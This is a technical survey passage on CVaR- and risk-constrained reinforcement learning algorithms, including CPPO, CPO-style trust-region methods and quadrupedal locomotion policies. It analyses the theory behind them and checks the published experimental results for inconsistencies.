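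Kim and colleagues compared their algorithm with five others, including CVaR-CPO, CPPO and a version of WCSAC that learns the cost distribution. They set α to 0.75 and trained with five random seeds on four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking-robot tasks. On all six tasks, their algorithm earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed below the cost threshold. The WCSAC variant earned more in Safety Gymnasium but exceeded the threshold. Their algorithm took almost ten hours to train on one navigation task, about twice as long as CVaR-CPO.

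They suggest that the guarantee of optimality explains the advantage, but the experiments can't establish this. They used neural networks and, for a fair comparison, removed the augmented state from their method and CVaR-CPO, so the theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm they ran. The main comparison also reports the average cost per step, which can be below the threshold even if the CVaR is above its limit.

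A separate test measured the tail of the cost distribution directly by running each trained policy for 500 episodes of a navigation task. Raising α made high costs rarer. Among three risk measures tuned to give similar average costs, CVaR left the widest spread between the median and 99th-percentile costs. Unlike CVaR, which weights the whole tail equally, the other two measures put extra weight on the very worst episodes.

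### Regret bounds without strong duality

Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, study an agent that has to learn the environment's transition probabilities over K episodes. They bound its total constraint violation and its regret, the total return it loses compared with the best permitted policy.

They constrain entropic risk instead of CVaR. If U is the total of some desirable quantity in an episode, the constraint is

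(1/a) log E[e^(aU)] ≥ B, with a < 0.

Low values of U make the exponential large, so rare bad episodes count for more. Like CVaR, this measure has a formula with an extra variable to optimise, so Ghosh and Moharrami also add a budget to the state and search over its starting value. They round the budget to a grid and assume that a policy based on the state and budget can be optimal.

With high probability, total regret and total violation over K episodes grow no faster than K^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The averages per episode therefore shrink as K^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Earlier algorithms for mean-cost constraints achieved totals that grow only as √K, so the same reduction takes 100 times as many episodes.

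Part of the difference comes from the possible duality gap. The proof bounds regret plus λ times the violation, for any λ up to a cap of K^(1/4). An agent that breaks the constraint may earn more than the best permitted policy, which makes its regret negative. Strong duality would limit this advantage. Without it, the proof uses the largest conceivable advantage, which is H per episode, where H is now the number of steps and each step's reward is at most 1. Over K episodes this adds up to HK, and dividing by the cap gives a violation bound of about H·K^(3/4).

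The bounds also contain the factor (e^(|a|H) − 1)/|a|, which is about 485 million for |a| = 1 and 20 steps. Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total violation, so a small total doesn't mean the agent was safe throughout training.

Ghosh and Moharrami tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid for 15,000 episodes. With |a| = 0.0001 and B = 2.2, the final policies met the constraint exactly and earned 2.80. They fell slightly short with B = 2.6, at 2.57, and also fell short with B = 2.9, at 2.80. At such a small |a|, entropic risk is almost the same as the mean. A variance of 10 would separate the two by only about 0.0005, so this setting barely tests protection against bad episodes. Ghosh and Moharrami expect their analysis to extend to CVaR but leave the bounds to future work.

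### How the guarantees compare with the 2017 theorems

| Work | Constraint | Optimum | Rate | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | CVaR or chance constraint on episode cost | Local | None | Smooth policies in finite tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | CVaR of per-step cost | Stationary point for ν | About 1/ε⁸ iterations | Neural networks, given a near-optimal solver |
| Kim and colleagues | CVaR or another spectral measure of episode cost | Global | None | Tables over a finite augmented state |
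| Ghosh and Moharrami | Entropic risk of total utility | Global | Average regret and violation shrink as K^(−1/4) | Tables over a finite state and a budget grid |

The two global results depend on tables that grow quickly with the number of possible budgets. Lee and colleagues avoid the tables by constraining individual steps and assuming that the policy solver works. None of the three later results gives a rate for a CVaR limit on episode cost.

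Other researchers changed the constraint. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the distribution of accumulated cost and uses it to split a constraint on whole episodes into constraints on individual states, which are enforced with multipliers. The paper reports that the method performs well against leading alternatives in several environments. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) limits a quantile of the cost, which amounts to a VaR constraint. It estimates the quantile's gradient directly from samples and proves that the method converges.

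## First experiments: optimal stopping and advertising

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on two problems. In one, a buyer decides when to buy, and in the other, a program chooses ads for website visitors. They report that the constrained policies perform worse on average but have better tails. However, in the buying problem a trivial policy beats every policy the algorithms learned, and in the advertising problem the reported CVaR can't be the average of the worst 5% of episodes.

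### The buying problem

The price starts at 1, and the buyer has 20 steps. At each step, the buyer either accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait. After a wait, the price doubles with probability 0.65 and halves with probability 0.35. A buyer still waiting at step 20 must pay the current price. The discount factor is 0.95. With costs changed to rewards, this is the problem of pricing an American option, a standard test for risk-sensitive algorithms.

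The algorithms minimise the average total cost, and the constraint applies to the same total. Either its CVaR at α = 0.95 must be at most 3, or the probability of a cost of 3 or more must be at most 5%. The trajectory-based policies observe the price and the time, and the actor-critic policies also observe the remaining budget. After training, Chow and colleagues ran each policy 10,000 times:

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
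|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR (SPSA) | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR (semi-trajectory) | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
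| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Both unconstrained policies exceed the CVaR limit, and all three CVaR-constrained policies meet it. The policy gradient version cuts the CVaR by 55% but raises the mean cost by 70%. The two actor-critic versions cut the CVaR by about 35% and raise the mean cost by about 20%. Since any CVaR up to 3 is acceptable, the actor-critic versions solve the stated problem better.

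The chance-constrained actor-critic policy meets its limit, because its VaR is below 3. But its CVaR, mean and standard deviation are all higher than those of the unconstrained actor-critic policy. Chow and colleagues write that the constrained algorithms have less worst-case variability than the unconstrained ones, which isn't true of this one. The worst 5% of episodes could get worse because a chance constraint doesn't limit how bad they can be.

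### A policy that beats all seven

A buyer who accepts the first price pays 1 in every episode, so the mean and the CVaR are both 1. All seven learned policies have a higher mean and a CVaR of at least 2.

Waiting raises the expected cost in this problem. If the price is c, the expected price one step later is 1.475c. Waiting once and then buying therefore costs 0.1 + 0.95 × 1.475c on average, or about 0.1 + 1.40c, which is always more than c. Working backwards from the last step shows that buying at once is the best policy for minimizing expected cost.

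The printed rules also set a "maximum cost threshold" K of 5, but the formula charges the larger of K and the price. Every purchase would then cost at least 5, and the total would exceed 3 even after 20 steps of discounting, so the table can't come from that formula. Chow and colleagues presumably meant the smaller of the two, which caps the price at 5. With this cap, buying immediately is still the best policy.

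The algorithms may have settled at poor local optima, but the simulation may also have followed different rules. The VaR of 1.283 in the SPSA row is exactly the discounted total of 20 waiting charges, with nothing paid for the goods. With a CVaR of 2.145, the mean can be at most 0.95 × 1.283 + 0.05 × 2.145 = 1.326, which is the reported mean. Nearly 95% of the episodes must therefore have cost almost exactly 1.283. This suggests the simulated buyer could reach the end without buying anything. In the semi-trajectory row, the same calculation gives a maximum mean of 1.336, but the reported mean is 1.343. The looser definition of CVaR, which includes every episode tied with the VaR, might explain the difference.

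A comparison with the exact solution would have exposed these problems. Chow and colleagues write that an exact solution is infeasible because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the price depends only on how many times it has risen and fallen, so there are k + 1 possible prices at step k. The whole problem has 231 combinations of price and time, few enough to handle in a spreadsheet.

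The test also can't show the benefit of tracking past cost. A buyer still waiting at step k has paid only k waiting charges, so the time determines the accumulated cost, and the budget adds no information for a given ν.

### Slack in the constraint

All three CVaR-constrained policies have a CVaR well below the limit of 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality and cite two earlier papers whose experiments show the same pattern. But the best policy in this problem has a CVaR of 1, so the constraint shouldn't be tight even for an algorithm that finds it.

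The policies are still more cautious than the constraint requires, and convergence to a local optimum is only one possible reason. If the algorithm converges with the CVaR below the limit, λ should be zero, and the policy should be a local optimum for mean cost alone. Training may instead have stopped while λ was still falling, when the objective still penalized CVaR even though the policy already met the constraint. The paper doesn't report the final values of λ, so a reader can't tell which happened.

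Chow and colleagues suggest using up the slack in the CVaR constraint by combining the constrained policy with the unconstrained one. They argue that, because CVaR is convex, some "linear combination" of the two must meet the limit exactly at a lower mean cost. The conclusion is right if the buyer chooses one of the two policies at random before each episode. As the probability of choosing the unconstrained policy rises from 0 to 1, the mean cost falls steadily and the CVaR moves continuously from 2.000 to 4.464, so the CVaR equals the limit of 3 at some point.

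But CVaR is concave for a random choice between policies, although it is convex for weighted sums of random costs, as the previous section explained, so convexity is the wrong reason. Variance has the same two properties, according to *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022), and *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes the concavity for a class of risk measures built from CVaR. Random choice therefore uses up the slack faster than a weighted average would imply.

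The weighted average of the two policy gradient policies' CVaRs reaches 3 when the unconstrained policy has a weight of 41%. Because of the concavity, the buyer can choose the unconstrained policy at most 41% of the time. The mean cost of the mixture is then at least 1.66, well above the semi-trajectory policy's 1.343.

Convexity would apply if the buyer could split the order, with one policy deciding when to buy part of the goods and the other deciding when to buy the rest, along the same price path. The total cost would then be a weighted sum of two random costs, and its CVaR would be at most the weighted average of their CVaRs. "Linear combination" could also mean averaging the parameters θ of the two policies, but that guarantees nothing about the CVaR.

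### The 2014 version of the test

Chow and Ghavamzadeh used a milder version of the problem, which they present as buying a house. The price rises by 50% or falls by 20% at each step, with the same probabilities, waiting charge and discount factor as in the later test. They set α to 0.9 and ran each trained policy 1,000 times:

| Algorithm | CVaR limit | Mean cost | CVaR | Probability of reaching the limit |
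|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | – | 0.878 | 2.086 | 5.8% |
| Policy gradient, CVaR | 1.9 | 1.113 | 1.762 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | – | 1.196 | 2.648 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR (SPSA) | 2.5 | 1.203 | 2.387 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR (semi-trajectory) | 2.5 | 1.217 | 2.389 | 2.6% |

The constrained policies again meet their limits, with less slack than in 2017. For the actor-critic algorithms, CVaR is about 10% lower with the constraint and the mean is less than 2% higher, so the constraint seems to barely worsen average performance. But the difference in means is within the sampling error of 1,000 runs, as are the differences in the probability of reaching the limit. The two families of algorithms also had different limits, which Chow and Ghavamzadeh attribute to the algorithms' different policy classes.

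Waiting is again worse than buying immediately, because waiting once and then buying costs about 0.1 + 1.19c on average. No policy that follows the stated rules can have a mean cost below 1, but the unconstrained policy gradient reportedly achieved 0.878. With 1,000 runs, that is more than seven standard errors below the minimum, so chance can't explain it, and the reported simulation can't have followed the rules as written.

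Unlike the later paper, this one gives the training settings. The trajectory-based algorithm made 1,000 updates with 100 episodes each, so about ten episodes in each batch lay in the tail. At update i, its step sizes were

η_ν = 0.01/i^0.55, η_θ = 0.05/i^0.8, η_λ = 0.1/i.

The exponents satisfy the convergence conditions, but those conditions concern only the limit of infinitely many updates. In the run, ν had smaller steps than θ until update 625, although ν is supposed to be the fastest variable. λ, which is supposed to be the slowest, had the largest steps for about the first 30 updates.

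λ also had little room to move. Its step sizes over the whole run sum to about 0.75, so a constant λ-gradient of 0.2 would have raised it by only 0.15. The starting value of λ, which the paper doesn't give, may therefore have influenced the result. By the last update λ's step size was 0.0001, so the parameters would have appeared to converge whether or not they had reached a solution.

### The advertising simulator

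In the second 2017 test, each episode consists of 15 successive decisions about which advertisement to show the same website visitor, and the aim is to maximise total clicks. Most advertising systems treat each visit as if it came from a new person and choose the advertisement most likely to get a click now. The simulator came from Adobe, which had trained it on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The simulator describes the visitor by 31 numbers, and the policy chooses among four classes of advertisement. Each click earns a reward of 1, discounted by 0.98 per step.

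In the journal version, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state the constraint as a floor on the return. The average over the worst 5% of episodes must be at least 0.12 clicks. They report these results:

| Algorithm | Mean clicks | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.396 | 1.898 | 1.000 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR | 0.287 | 0.914 | 1.795 | 0.126 |
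| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR | 0.253 | 0.634 | 1.890 | 0.137 |

The constraint reduced clicks by 28% for the policy gradient algorithm and by 56% for the actor-critic algorithm, and it raised the reported CVaR above the floor of 0.12 in both cases.

These CVaRs can't be averages over the worst 5% of episodes. Even a single click at the last step gives a return of 0.98¹⁴, or about 0.75, so under the policy with the highest mean return, 0.581, at most 77% of visitors can have clicked. The limit is lower for the other three policies. Under every policy, at least 23% of visitors had a return of zero, so the average over the worst 5% is zero and neither constrained policy meets the stated floor.

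The numbers fit an average over the worst 95% of visitors, which leaves out only the best 5%. The VaR column supports this reading. The first policy's value of 1.000 is plausible as a 95% quantile, but if it were the 5% quantile, at least 95% of visitors would have had a return of 1 or more, and the mean couldn't be 0.396. The cause is probably a confusion of conventions. The paper sets α to 0.05, and if the code used that number as the confidence level, the tail would contain 95% of episodes.

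On this reading, the unconstrained actor-critic policy got no clicks from at least 95% of visitors. All its clicks came from the rest, who averaged at least 11.6 discounted clicks each out of a possible 13.1. The constrained policy got less than half as many clicks in total, but from a larger share of visitors. A company might want this wider spread, but it is different from protection against rare bad outcomes. It doesn't support the claim in Chow and colleagues' introduction that the algorithms guarantee a lower bound on worst-case revenue.

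### Sample sizes and missing comparisons

The 2017 paper used 500,000 sample trajectories for the buying problem and a million for the advertising problem. In the pseudocode, this number is the batch size for one update. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, each update in the buying problem had about 25,000 trajectories in the tail, far more than would be practical in most applications. The paper doesn't give step sizes or the number of updates, so readers can't calculate the total amount of training.

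The 10,000 evaluation runs put about 500 episodes in the tail, enough to measure the CVaR of one trained policy fairly well. They don't show how much the result would change if training were repeated with a different random seed. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so differences between algorithms, such as the small one between the two CVaR-constrained actor-critic versions, could be due to chance.

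Neither paper compares a CVaR constraint with a mean-cost constraint. These tasks aren't suited to the comparison because the constraint and the objective concern the same quantity, and limiting the average cost doesn't help an algorithm that already minimises it. A suitable task would have a separate safety cost, like the warehouse robot's collisions, and would let a policy earn more reward by taking more risk. Later researchers used a deep-network version of the 2014 algorithm as a baseline for their own methods.

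## Adding a CVaR constraint to PPO

The trajectory-based algorithm runs a batch of episodes, takes one small policy step and discards the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes many policy steps with each batch. In 2022, Ying and colleagues added a CVaR constraint to PPO to make CPPO. CPPO achieved higher returns than PPO on five simulated robots, though the gain is clear on only one of them. The constraint's threshold changes during training, so the user no longer sets a fixed safety limit.

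### PPO's clipped update

A batch from an old policy becomes less informative as the new policy moves away from it. PPO measures the change for each action with the ratio

ρ = π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old),

where θ_old are the parameters that produced the batch. Each action also has an advantage A, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. PPO maximises the batch average of

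min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" moves ρ to the nearest value in the given range.

With ε = 0.2, an action with A = 2 contributes 2ρ to the objective until ρ reaches 1.2. Its contribution then stays at 2.4, so making the action even more likely doesn't increase the objective. An action with A = −2 contributes −2ρ until ρ falls to 0.8, and its contribution stays at −1.6 below that. If a bad action has become more likely, say with ρ = 1.5, the clip doesn't apply and the update can still make the action less likely.

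CPPO's code builds on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library. The library's documentation page, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, lists the defaults as 4,000 time steps per batch, up to 80 policy steps on each batch, and ε = 0.2.

### CPPO line by line

CPPO has no separate safety cost. It maximises the expected return and requires the average return over the worst 1 − α share of episodes to be at least β. With R as the discounted return, the Lagrangian is

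L(θ, η, λ) = −E[R] + λ ( E[(η − R)⁺] / (1 − α) − η + β ).

Here η is the VaR variable ν with its sign reversed (not a step size), so it marks the return below which the tail begins.

In each round, CPPO runs N episodes and then makes five updates:

1. It lowers η if more than a share 1 − α of the episodes have returns of η or less, and raises η if fewer do. The size of the change is proportional to λ, as in the 2014 algorithm.
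2. It moves θ to increase PPO's clipped objective and to make episodes with returns below η less likely. Each such episode has a penalty of λ(η − R)/(1 − α).
3. It changes λ in proportion to the bracket in the Lagrangian, which is positive when the tail falls short of β.
4. It fits the critic to the returns it observed.
5. It resets β from the returns of the same episodes.

Suppose that ten episodes have returns of 2, 6, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, with α = 0.8, η = 10, λ = 1 and β = 6. Three episodes have returns of 10 or less, which is more than 20%, so η falls. The two worst episodes have penalties of 40 and 20, and the others have none. The two worst returns average 4, and the bracket is the gap between β and this average, 6 − 10 + 6 = 2. The bracket is positive, so λ rises.

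The paper's detailed pseudocode has two sign errors. It subtracts the gradient of the clipped objective where the derivation requires adding it, which would make good actions less likely. The critic's update also has the wrong sign and would increase the prediction error. Both are almost certainly misprints, because an agent trained this way could not have earned the returns the paper reports.

The pseudocode averages the clipped objective over time steps but sums the penalty over them, so in a 1,000-step episode the penalty has 1,000 times the relative weight it has in the Lagrangian. The penalty also isn't clipped, so PPO's protection against large policy changes doesn't apply to it.

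### The moving threshold

Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed β makes little sense while the policy is improving. They therefore set β to the average return of the worst K episodes of the previous round, with K/N larger than 1 − α.

With K = 3, the ten episodes above give β = 6, because the three worst returns are 2, 6 and 10. If the next batch has the same returns, the average of the worst two is still 4, and the policy misses its target by 2. This happens with almost any policy, because adding better episodes to a tail raises its average, so β exceeds the current CVaR unless all the returns in the wider tail are equal. Apart from sampling noise, a policy can meet the constraint only while its tail is improving quickly. Once the policy stops improving, it violates the constraint in every round and λ keeps rising. As λ grows, the mean return matters less, so a long enough run approaches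 maximising CVaR alone.

β also follows the policy downwards. If every return fell by 5, β would fall by 5 one round later, and the gap would be 2 again. A user who needs the worst 20% of episodes to earn at least 10 on average has no way to tell CPPO so. The user chooses α, K/N and the step size for λ, which together determine how much training emphasises the tail. Keeping β fixed would restore the limit, and it would also be closer to the 2017 convergence theorems, which assume a constant one.

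### From return range to robustness

Ying and colleagues wanted policies that keep working when the environment or the sensors differ from those in training. Their theory uses the value function range, the difference between the expected return from the best state and from the worst. If a disturbance changes the transition probabilities, the loss in expected return is at most

γ/(1 − γ) · d · (value function range),

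where d is the largest share of probability that the disturbance moves to different next states, for any state and action. (The theorem has an extra factor of 2, which the proof doesn't need.) With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the loss could be 99% of the range. A similar bound covers errors in observation, with d measuring how much the error changes the action probabilities and a second term that depends on the largest possible reward.

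A narrower range of state values gives a tighter bound, so Ying and colleagues propose raising the value of the worst states. Maximising the single worst value would make the policy too cautious, so they use the CVaR of the starting states' values instead. They prove that this is never lower than the CVaR of the return, which is easier to estimate. A policy that keeps the CVaR of the return at or above the limit β therefore has an average value of at least β across its worst starting states.

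This doesn't show that the constraint makes a policy more robust. The range depends on the best state as well as the worst. If the worst value rises from 10 to 20 while the best rises from 50 to 100, the range grows from 40 to 80 and the bound doubles. The constraint also applies only to starting states, while the range covers every state, including one where the robot has just fallen over. Even if the bound on the loss decreases, the actual loss may not.

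Another theorem limits how much the constraint can reduce the return. If the best unconstrained policy has expected return J and no episode can return more than M, the best constrained policy has expected return at least (J − αM)/(1 − α). For J = 80, M = 100 and α = 0.9, this lower bound is −100, so the guarantee is very weak at the confidence levels people usually choose.

### Results on simulated robots

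Ying and colleagues tested CPPO on five walking and swimming robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, training each algorithm on each task with ten random seeds. Their baselines included PPO, a plain policy gradient and a deep-network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 algorithm. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation across seeds. The last column is CPPO's lead over PPO divided by the standard error of the difference.

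| Task | Plain policy gradient | 2014 algorithm | PPO | CPPO | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 ± 0 | 7 ± 4 | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 ± 531 | 929 ± 563 | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 629 ± 229 | 597 ± 220 | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 0.7 |
| Swimmer | 48.3 ± 11.3 | 55.4 ± 18.8 | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 182.5 ± 46.0 | 4.1 |
| Hopper | 888 ± 210 | 1,039 ± 21 | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 1.5 |

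CPPO has the highest mean in every task, but its lead is clearly larger than noise only in Swimmer. In Hopper, its results vary much less between seeds than PPO's, which suggests fewer failed training runs.

The 2014 algorithm does far worse than CPPO, but this is weak evidence about its constraint. The algorithm uses the plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping, and it scores close to the plain policy gradient in every task. Ying and colleagues attribute CPPO's advantage to better optimisation.

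Adding a constraint never raises the highest achievable return, so CPPO's lead over PPO can't come from a better optimum. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising poor episodes also raises the average return. If so, the CVaR term helps training, for instance by giving more weight to the episodes in which the robot falls.

The main results include only the return, not the CVaR of the trained policies or whether the constraint held, so they can't establish that CPPO reduces tail risk more than PPO does.

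The robustness tests altered the robots' masses, added Gaussian noise to the trained policies' observations, or had an attacker shift those observations in a harmful direction. CPPO scored clearly higher than the other algorithms in Swimmer and Hopper under all three disturbances, and in HalfCheetah under attack. However, it already led PPO by 50% in Swimmer without any disturbance, so a higher score under disturbance doesn't mean that it lost less. The plain policy gradient and the 2014 algorithm lost little. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the low values of both algorithms' policies in all states, which left little reward to lose.

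### A clipped penalty for a walking robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, adapted the approach to a four-legged robot that follows velocity commands. Like CPPO, their method constrains the tail of the return. They trained a family of policies for tails ranging from the worst 5% of episodes to the worst 75%.

They found that using the 2017 policy gradient directly was fragile and gave three reasons. Estimates from whole episodes are noisy. A few extreme returns can produce a very large policy step, especially when the tail is small and the penalty is divided by a small number. Waiting for episodes to end is also inefficient when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel.

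Zeng and Dixit therefore cut episodes off after T steps and add the critic's prediction of the remaining return. If x is the amount by which this estimate falls below η, or zero if it doesn't, the policy minimises

−E[PPO's clipped objective] + λ/(1 − α) · E[ min( ρx, (1 + δ)x ) ],

where δ sets the clipping range for the penalty.

As printed, this clip works in the wrong direction. With x = 10 and δ = 0.2, the penalty keeps falling as ρ drops below 0.8, so the clip doesn't limit how far the update can suppress an action. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, the penalty stays at 12, so it no longer discourages an action that has become more likely. The equivalent of PPO's rule for a bad action would be max(ρx, (1 − δ)x).

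The threshold β also changes during training. It is a running average of the VaR, which for returns is never below the CVaR. Zeng and Dixit chose this to keep the constraint active. λ therefore climbs to its cap when the policy stops improving, and the cap determines the final trade-off between the average return and the CVaR.

Training used 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground and took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In ten runs with a 25% tail, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar return. CPPO was unstable and converged more slowly. It lacked both the clipped penalty and the critic's estimate of the remaining return, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

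Zeng and Dixit then tested the policies in eight simulated settings that differed from training, using ten seeds per tail size and 1,000 parallel simulations per policy. The 5% policy had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR when the velocity readings drifted or the joint commands arrived late. Policies with smaller tails also did better on rough ground and when the simulator pushed the robot. The 25% policy was best with changed friction or out-of-date observations, and PPO was best with changed joint gains or on a slope. The abstract's claim of nearly twice the performance in unseen environments holds in two of the eight settings.

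They also ran three of the policies on a real robot, a Unitree Go2:

| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% tail | 100% | 1.05 |
| Flat | 25% tail | 100% | 1.31 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 5% tail | 55% | 0.95 |
| Ramp | 25% tail | 70% | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 |
| Turf over hidden cones | 5% tail | 85% | 1.01 |
| Turf over hidden cones | 25% tail | 60% | 1.14 |
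| Turf over hidden cones | PPO | 55% | 1.09 |

On the ramp, the PPO policy often lost its balance, while the 5% policy took short steps and failed to climb it in 30% of trials. On the turf, the 5% policy stayed upright most often.

These results are encouraging but imprecise. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and terrain, but 15 trials can't produce success rates of 55%, 70% or 85%. All the rates are possible with 20 trials. With either number, the 40-point gap on the ramp is more than two standard errors, and the 30-point gap on the turf is about two. Zeng and Dixit also write that PPO had the highest reward rate on the turf, but in their table the 25% policy has the highest.

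### Choosing a policy with a bandit

No policy was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit use a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among them as the robot walks. The algorithm scores each policy by its average return so far plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for policies that have been tried less often or have more variable returns. It then runs the highest-scoring policy for a short episode, updates the scores, and repeats.

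In seven trials per terrain, the bandit settled on PPO for flat ground and the 25% policy for the ramp within 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out the 5% policy and split its choices between PPO and the 25% policy.

The turf result shows a weakness in the design. The bandit rejected the policy with the highest success rate, 85%, in favour of two that succeeded in 60% and 55% of trials, because those earned more reward per second. Training made the policies cautious to different degrees, but the bandit chooses among them only by average return. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that it does not account for the risk of running a policy or favour safer policies with lower rewards.

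### Other PPO variants

In the per-step constraint of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, the penalty is part of each step's reward, so PPO's clipping covers it without modification.

Another approach drops the constraint and optimises CVaR directly. *Return Capping* (2025) includes a baseline called CVaR-PPO that applies the clipped update only to the worst episodes in each batch. With a 20% tail, it ignores the best 80% of episodes. In the paper's experiments, CVaR-PPO still beats the standard CVaR policy gradient in some environments.

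*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) keeps a mean-cost constraint and adds a penalty for actions on which five separately trained cost critics disagree. The confidence level α in the penalty only rescales the disagreement, so the method doesn't target a particular share of the worst episodes. The multiplier λ applies to both the penalty and the cost, so both terms vanish when the mean cost is well within budget. In one task, λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates.

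Across seven algorithms and five tasks, Hou and colleagues found that 18 of 175 trained policies met the mean-cost budget but had a CVaR above it. They ran each policy for only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. The "CPPO" in their comparison is their own PPO variant that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes, not Ying and colleagues' algorithm.

*FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) applies CPPO's Lagrangian to stock trading and, in a related method, uses a language model's stock recommendations to scale trade sizes. It gives α = 0.05 as an example for the worst 5% of outcomes, but its formula divides by 1 − α. Using that value in the formula would constrain the worst 95% of outcomes, which is almost the same as constraining the average.

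Researchers have also applied CVaR to fine-tuning language models, where an episode is one response and a learned reward model scores it. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) maximises the average score of the worst responses. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the tail share as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining. A second network, trained with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, predicts the VaR threshold for each prompt and tail share. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained for one tail share each.

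Neither of the two CVaR methods has a constraint or a multiplier, so users can choose how much of the tail to emphasise in training but can't set a limit on how harmful the worst responses may be. Other language-model methods that Liu and colleagues cite do have a safety constraint, but it limits only the expected harmfulness.

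## Trust-region methods with tail constraints

Trust-region methods set an explicit limit on how much the policy can change in one update and look for the best step within it, whereas PPO's clipping only removes the incentive for large changes. A small change in the policy can change its average cost only slightly, so the limit makes it possible to bound how far one update can overshoot a safety limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to develop CPO, an algorithm for mean-cost constraints. Later researchers adapted CPO to tail constraints, mostly by replacing the tail with a formula that needs only the mean and variance of the episode cost.

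### How CPO chooses a step

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is PPO's advantage calculated for cost instead of reward. If an old policy π has this advantage function, the expected discounted cost of a new policy π′ differs from that of π by exactly

E_π′[Z] − E_π[Z] = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ A_C(s, a) ],

where the states and actions on the right come from running π′. The agent hasn't run π′ yet, so CPO takes the states from the old policy's episodes and changes only the action probabilities. For small policy changes, the resulting error is much smaller than the change itself. CPO approximates the return in the same way, and each update then solves this problem:

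maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to E_π[Z] + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ β

and average KL divergence between π and π′ ≤ δ.

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within δ of the old one form the trust region.

For a neural network, CPO simplifies the problem further. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c the current mean cost minus the limit. CPO solves

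maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

Suppose there are two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step can have a length of at most 1. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 5), and let the mean cost be 2 below the limit. Without the cost constraint, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the return by 5 and the cost by 4. CPO instead takes the step (0.92, 0.4), which raises the return by 4.35 and brings the cost exactly to the limit. A Lagrangian method would choose the same direction with λ = 0.54. CPO calculates this weight from scratch at every update, so the weight doesn't lag behind when the policy changes.

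If the mean cost were 7 above the limit, no step of length 1 could remove the violation. CPO would then take a recovery step, which ignores the return and reduces the cost as fast as possible. Here that step is (0, −1), which cuts the cost by 5. The next update could remove the remaining violation of 2 and still raise the return by 1.15.

The linear approximations may be wrong, so CPO finishes with a line search that shortens the proposed step until estimates from the batch satisfy the constraint. H has a row and a column for every parameter and is too large to invert directly, so CPO approximates the products it needs iteratively. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still consider the computation involving H a drawback and cite evidence that simpler gradient methods can perform as well or better.

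### The bound on a single update

If the policy changes by no more than the trust region allows and satisfies the approximate constraint, Achiam and colleagues prove that its true mean cost is at most

β + √(2δ) · γm / (1 − γ)².

Here m is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound holds even if the new policy visits different states from the old one.

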